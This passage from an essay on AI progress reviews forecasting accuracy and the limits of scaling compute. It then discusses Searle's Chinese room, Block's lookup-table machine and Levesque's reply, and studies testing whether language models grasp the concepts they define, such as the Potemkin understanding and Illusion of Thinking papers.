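If the product were above 1, each improvement would make the next come sooner. At 0.64, the arrival of AI researchers would cause a burst of progress that gradually slowed down. If labor were all that mattered, the product would be 0.95. Since these are estimates for one company, a modest error could put the true value above 1. The calculation also includes growth only in the number of AI researchers, not in their ability. If they became much better than people at choosing experiments, they would learn more from each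 chip, and estimates based on human researchers would no longer apply.

When the model leaves out labor, halving the growth of computing power reduces the growth of time horizons by 50%. Adding labor lowers that reduction only to about 45% if human staff numbers keep growing at OpenAI's recent rate of 1.6 times a year. A software-only singularity therefore requires AI to add far more research labor than hiring can.

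In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report an early test of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They see a widening gap between open-ended tasks and tasks whose answers a program can check, on which AI has improved very quickly. If that gap persists, automated research would help most with the parts of research that are easy to score, such as making existing training code run faster. Kapoor and his coauthors plan to repeat the test as models improve, which matters because results from one generation of models can become outdated within months.

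### Institutions and the pace of change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think when society feels the effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. This argument applies whether the improvement comes from chips, spending or automated research. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they also consider "normal" despite their enormous effects.

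Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as one example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but testing them on patients takes years. If discovery takes four years and trials take eight, an AI that made discovery instantaneous would shorten the total from twelve years to eight, and a thousand times more computing power would not shorten it any further. Kapoor and colleagues treat such delays as something to work on, for example by finding out which tests a computer simulation could replace. They criticize both people who ignore the delays and people who want to keep every existing rule because it slows AI down.

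The argument is weaker for work that AI companies can do internally. A lab that uses AI to improve its training methods needs no regulator's approval and no new customers. Capabilities could therefore advance far ahead of their use elsewhere, and institutions would eventually adopt much more powerful technology than they had started preparing for.

### Have forecasters expected too much?

Recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened.

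| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
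| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

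Todd was more optimistic than most but still made two forecasts that were much too low. One reason was that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends, and the new one continued. The other reason was that Todd misread low scores. Although small in percentage points, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the next similar step leads to 8% rather than 6%.

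Since 2024, software has been a bigger surprise than hardware. Gordon Bell had found the opposite in his own forecasts, with hardware arriving sooner than he expected and software later.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This fits the view that organizations adapt more slowly than models improve, although AI companies' revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high.

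Spending on chips grew rapidly during the period these forecasts cover, so we can't use them to judge how well anyone would predict AI progress if spending were flat. A forecaster who learned from them to extrapolate the steepest recent trend would have done well since 2024, but would make a large error in the year spending stopped growing.

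## Does more computing power bring understanding?

More computing power has made AI more capable, but it can't settle whether AI understands anything. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, the best-known argument that computers don't understand, applies to computers of any speed. It is clearer that people can build intelligence without first understanding it, because developers have trained very capable systems without any accepted theory of how intelligence works.

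### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story never mentions whether he ate the hamburger, but such a program could answer that question because it contained a general description of what happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

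Searle (1980) answered this question with a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in pages of Chinese characters. The rules tell Searle which characters to pass back, identifying each one only by its shape. Unknown to Searle, the pages contain stories and questions, and the rules are so good that the replies look like a native speaker's. Searle still doesn't understand Chinese. He argues that a computer following the same rules has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

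In a BBC radio lecture, *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (1984), Searle set out the reasoning behind the story:

1. A program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols according to their form.
2. Minds have thoughts with content, such as a wish for a cold beer.
3. Rules about form are not enough to give symbols a meaning.

If all three are true, no program is enough by itself to give a computer a mind. Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which the Chinese room is meant to support.

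None of the premises is about speed or memory. A faster computer follows the same rules in less time, and a larger memory holds more symbols that mean nothing to the computer. Reviewing a book by Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books in 1999, Searle accepted all of Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power for the sake of argument but called them irrelevant, writing that more power "moves us not one bit closer to creating a conscious machine."

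Searle accepts that machines can think, since he considers brains to be machines. In Searle's argument, a device made of another material might think too if it had the brain's power to cause thought, but copying the pattern of a brain's signals would not be enough. Searle imagines a man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces the right answers, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. On this view, a computer that met even the highest estimate of the brain's computing power and simulated every signal would still only imitate understanding.

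Searle compares such a simulation to a simulated rainstorm, which gets nobody wet. The comparison holds only if understanding is more like rain than like arithmetic, because a simulated calculator produces real sums. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil replied that a well-designed artificial stomach could really digest a pizza, and that future machines would reproduce the brain's powers in the same way. Searle answered that a pocket calculator already reproduces a person's answers to arithmetic problems without reproducing the conscious thoughts that go with them.

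### Does the whole room understand?

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room and does the job of a computer's processor. The understanding belongs to the whole system, which also includes the rule book and the notes. Kurzweil pointed out that he understands English although none of his neurons do.

Searle replies that he could memorize the rule book, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then be the entire system and still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

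The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes several objections to this answer. The philosopher David Cole imagines asking the room personal questions in Chinese, such as how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The replies would not describe Searle. The same program might also answer questions in Korean as if it were a different person, and each apparent person might deny knowing the other's language. If running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, that mind is not Searle's, so we can't infer anything about it from his ignorance of Chinese.

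Cole's objection shows that "nothing here understands" doesn't follow from "Searle doesn't understand", but it doesn't show that a second mind exists. Searle thinks the only reason to believe in one is that the answers are good, and the dispute is over whether good answers are sufficient evidence.

Other critics would put the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, because they think words get their meaning from causal connections to the things they describe. Searle replies that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The man inside would receive an image of a hamburger as a string of digits, and he would have no way of knowing what the digits stood for.

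### Is speed part of intelligence?

Searle's story leaves out how slowly the room would work. The 70-billion-parameter language model discussed earlier needs about 140 billion operations for each token. A person doing one operation a second would take

140 billion seconds ÷ 31.6 million seconds in a year = about 4,400 years per token

A reply of a thousand tokens would take 4.4 million years. Kurzweil similarly guessed in his letter that the man would spend "millions of years" on a program billions of pages long. Searle replied that nobody was supposed to carry out the experiment, which only illustrates that handling symbols, even in billions of steps, does not produce meaning.

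According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Fast Thinking* (1987) that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to protect itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. The slow room would therefore lack something that a fast computer running the same program has.

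The psychologist Steven Pinker uses speed differently, to question people's intuitions about Searle's room. He borrows an example from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in which someone waves a magnet in a dark room. Light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet makes such waves, but the room stays dark because they oscillate far too slowly to see. It would be a mistake to conclude that faster waves can't be light. Similarly, people may see no understanding in Searle's room only because he has slowed the process down so much.

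Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, thinks slowness doesn't rule out thought or consciousness. If aliens could think a thousand times faster than people, that would not show that people fail to understand their own languages.

Dennett's argument works well for capability. A program that takes an hour to notice a pedestrian can't drive a car, and a faster chip might be all it needs. The argument is weaker for understanding, since someone who takes a week to read a page of Chinese may understand it fully. Pinker's magnet example gives a good reason to distrust intuitions about the slow room, but is not evidence that a fast one understands.

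### Could a machine look up every answer?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, so two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even if only one were intelligent. His example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After each further sentence, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. The machine could talk as sensibly as the people who wrote the conversations, but Block thinks it has no intelligence of its own.

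The size of the table can be estimated. At 12 characters a second, a five-minute conversation has 3,600 characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, as much as a choice between two equally likely options. The number of possible conversations is then about

2^3,600 = 10^1,084

If each conversation took up just one byte, a petabyte (10^15 bytes) could store every possible conversation of about 50 characters, or four seconds of talk. Each doubling of storage adds one more character, so reaching five minutes would take about 3,550 further doublings. Storing one byte on every atom in the observable universe, around 10^80 in all, would cover about 22 seconds.

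The table needs only one good reply to each thing the judge might type, not every possible conversation. If the judge types half the characters, the table shrinks to about 2^1,800, or 10^542, entries, which is still too many to store.

Block knew that nobody could build the machine, but the argument is about what the word "intelligence" means, so the machine only has to be logically possible. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behavior rather than its inner workings.

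The AI researcher Hector Levesque thinks the physical impossibility matters. *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) replaces the Chinese room with a room where someone who can't add receives lists of twenty 10-digit numbers and must return their sums. Book A lists the answer to every possible list. A person using it isn't adding, but the book would need 10^200 entries. Book B is a pamphlet with a table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from right to left, carrying digits as needed. Levesque argues that someone who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

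Levesque accepts that a table would work for an easier task, adding two 10-digit numbers. The table would need 10^20 entries, which he described in 2009 as about the limit of what anyone could build. At five bytes each, the entries would fill 25 million of the 20-terabyte drives priced earlier, at a cost of about $14 billion. That is less than half the cost of the Colossus 2 data center. An AI company could now afford to fake the addition of two such numbers, but no improvement in storage will let anyone fake the addition of twenty this way.

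Levesque then asks Searle why we should believe that anyone could fake an unrestricted conversation in Chinese if nobody can fake something as simple as adding twenty numbers. A real rule book good enough for that conversation might teach Chinese to the person who memorized it.

### What follows from a compact program

Levesque's argument rules out the idea that language models work by looking up replies in a table of whole conversations. A 70-gigabyte model can't hold a table of all possible five-minute conversations. Even at one byte per conversation, the table could cover only about three seconds of talk. The model may have memorized famous passages and common phrases, but it has to compute most of a long conversation from smaller parts.

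A language model's parts needn't resemble the method a person would use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features inside the network estimated the rough size of the answer. Another worked like a small memorized table, which gave a last digit of 5 for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers said their tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

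The mismatch also makes a model's statements about its own understanding poor evidence. The Stanford entry reports a conversation in which ChatGPT said that it understood English words, then agreed that it lacked genuine comprehension.

A compact program can also make mistakes that a full table would not. It might use a shortcut that works for most questions people ask but fails on unusual ones. Testing can find such failures, and finding few of them is good evidence that the program has a general method.

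Searle's rule book contained rules for combining symbols, much like Book B, rather than a table of finished conversations, so an argument from compactness does not answer his. Levesque concedes that someone using Book B may not know that the marks on the page stand for numbers, but holds that this person can still add. Searle writes that a computer has no idea that "4" means 4, and he thinks understanding consists of that missing knowledge. They disagree about whether understanding is an ability or an awareness of meaning, which can't be settled by a size calculation.

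### Do people have to understand intelligence to build it?

Some critics accepted that machines could become intelligent but expected software to hold them back. In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) described a reverse Moore's law, in which programs became slower and more bloated as computers got faster. Large programs also broke easily. Lanier thought those who expected faster chips to produce superhuman machines had overlooked how badly people write software.

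Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who funded large brain research projects, and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that human-level software would first require a scientific understanding of human thought. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress toward that understanding, because the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated it turns out to be. They predicted that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether machines were about to overtake them.

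Kurzweil answered the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011), with three main points:

- **Software had improved enormously.** A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a gain of 43 million times. Faster processors supplied a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.
- **The brain's design can't be endlessly complicated.** The human genome, after compression, takes up about 50 million bytes, and perhaps half of that describes the brain.
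- **Programs could learn.** IBM's Watson, which had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, got much of its knowledge from 200 million pages of text instead of from programmers.

Allen and Greaves were wrong that an explanation of human thought had to come first. Nobody had one 12 years after their article, when GPT-4 was passing professional exams. Training had found parameters that worked without it. Search and learning, the two methods named in Sutton's "bitter lesson", don't require their users to know what the program will discover.

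Machine learning also weakened Lanier's objection. Ordinary software may be as bloated as ever, but the program that trains a simple language model can be a few hundred lines long. Most of the model's complexity is in its parameters, which no programmer writes.

Kurzweil was right that learning could replace hand-written knowledge. But in a 1999 letter he called reverse engineering the human brain "my primary thesis", and today's language models did not come from examining brains in microscopic detail. Their artificial neurons are only loosely based on real ones. Kurzweil and his critics both expected AI to depend more on brain science than it has. Kurzweil's argument from the genome also leaves out everything people learn after birth.

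Engineers still needed to understand a lot about training, such as how to adjust billions of parameters at once and how to balance model size against the amount of text. Gray had good reason to feel in 1999 that "something very fundamental" was missing, since many of these methods didn't exist yet. A theory of intelligence would also be useful now. Without one, developers mostly find out what a model can't do by testing it, and they can't be sure they have tested the right things.

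### Testing models for understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use the concepts they explain. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognize, write and edit examples of the same concepts.

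| Task, after a correct definition | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Recognize an example | 55% |
| Write an example | 40% |
| Edit an example | 40% |

The first figure is on a scale where random guessing counts as 100%, so the models were wrong in a little over a quarter of cases. In one example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then identified the word as not rhyming.

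The researchers argue that exams designed for people are valid for AI only if AI misunderstands things in the ways people do. A person who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always spot a rhyme, so an examiner needs to ask only for the definition. A correct definition from a model may not show that it can spot a rhyme. However, people also break rules they can explain, in grammar and statistics for example, so the models' failure rates would be easier to interpret alongside results from people who took the same tests.

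*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) drew more direct criticism than the first study. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made steadily harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so ten disks take at least 1,023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well with small stacks but failed completely at about ten disks. Giving models the solution method didn't help much. On a river-crossing puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong within about five moves.

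Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. It pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travelers had no solution when the boat held only three people, yet the study had marked models as failing for not solving them. It also reported that models could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi for 15 disks, although listing all 32,767 moves was impractical. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained errors, but the objection about impossible puzzles was correct.

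The Apple study therefore measured both whether a model knows a method and whether it can carry it out a thousand times without a slip. A model that got each move right 99.5% of the time would finish the ten-disk puzzle without a mistake less than 1% of the time. Few people would manage that either, but their mistakes wouldn't show that they didn't understand the rules.

Both studies tested models that are now well behind the best ones, so their failure rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Their test designs will stay useful for longer, because asking for a concept in several forms, or making a puzzle longer while keeping its rules, can show whether a model has learned a general method or a shortcut. But Searle's argument allows for a program that passes every such test without understanding, like the man in the room who gives correct answers in Chinese by following rules.

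### Why hardware forecasts leave the question open

A hardware forecast can help predict capability because researchers can estimate how test scores rise with compute, and later results can correct the estimates.

Nobody can make the same kind of estimate for understanding in Searle's sense, because there is no agreed way to measure it. Searle holds that once people know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behavior is no evidence of consciousness, so neither a higher score nor a faster chip would persuade him. He thought progress would have to come from learning how brains cause consciousness, and wrote in 1999 that "Moore's Law provides no answers" to that problem.

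If understanding is defined as a broad, reliable ability, hardware matters because it helps produce that ability. Moravec expected that machines would eventually discuss any subject as intelligently as any human, and thought it would then be "self-evident" that they had minds. He added that the engineers who knew a robot's mechanism best would be the last to admit that it had a mind, just as a brain shows no sign of intelligence under a microscope.

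In 2001 the researcher Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room thought experiment because it assumed a program that could pass for a native speaker, which was then close to science fiction. GPT-4.5 has since passed the five-minute Turing test described earlier, so such a program has largely become real, but philosophers still disagree about whether it understands anything.
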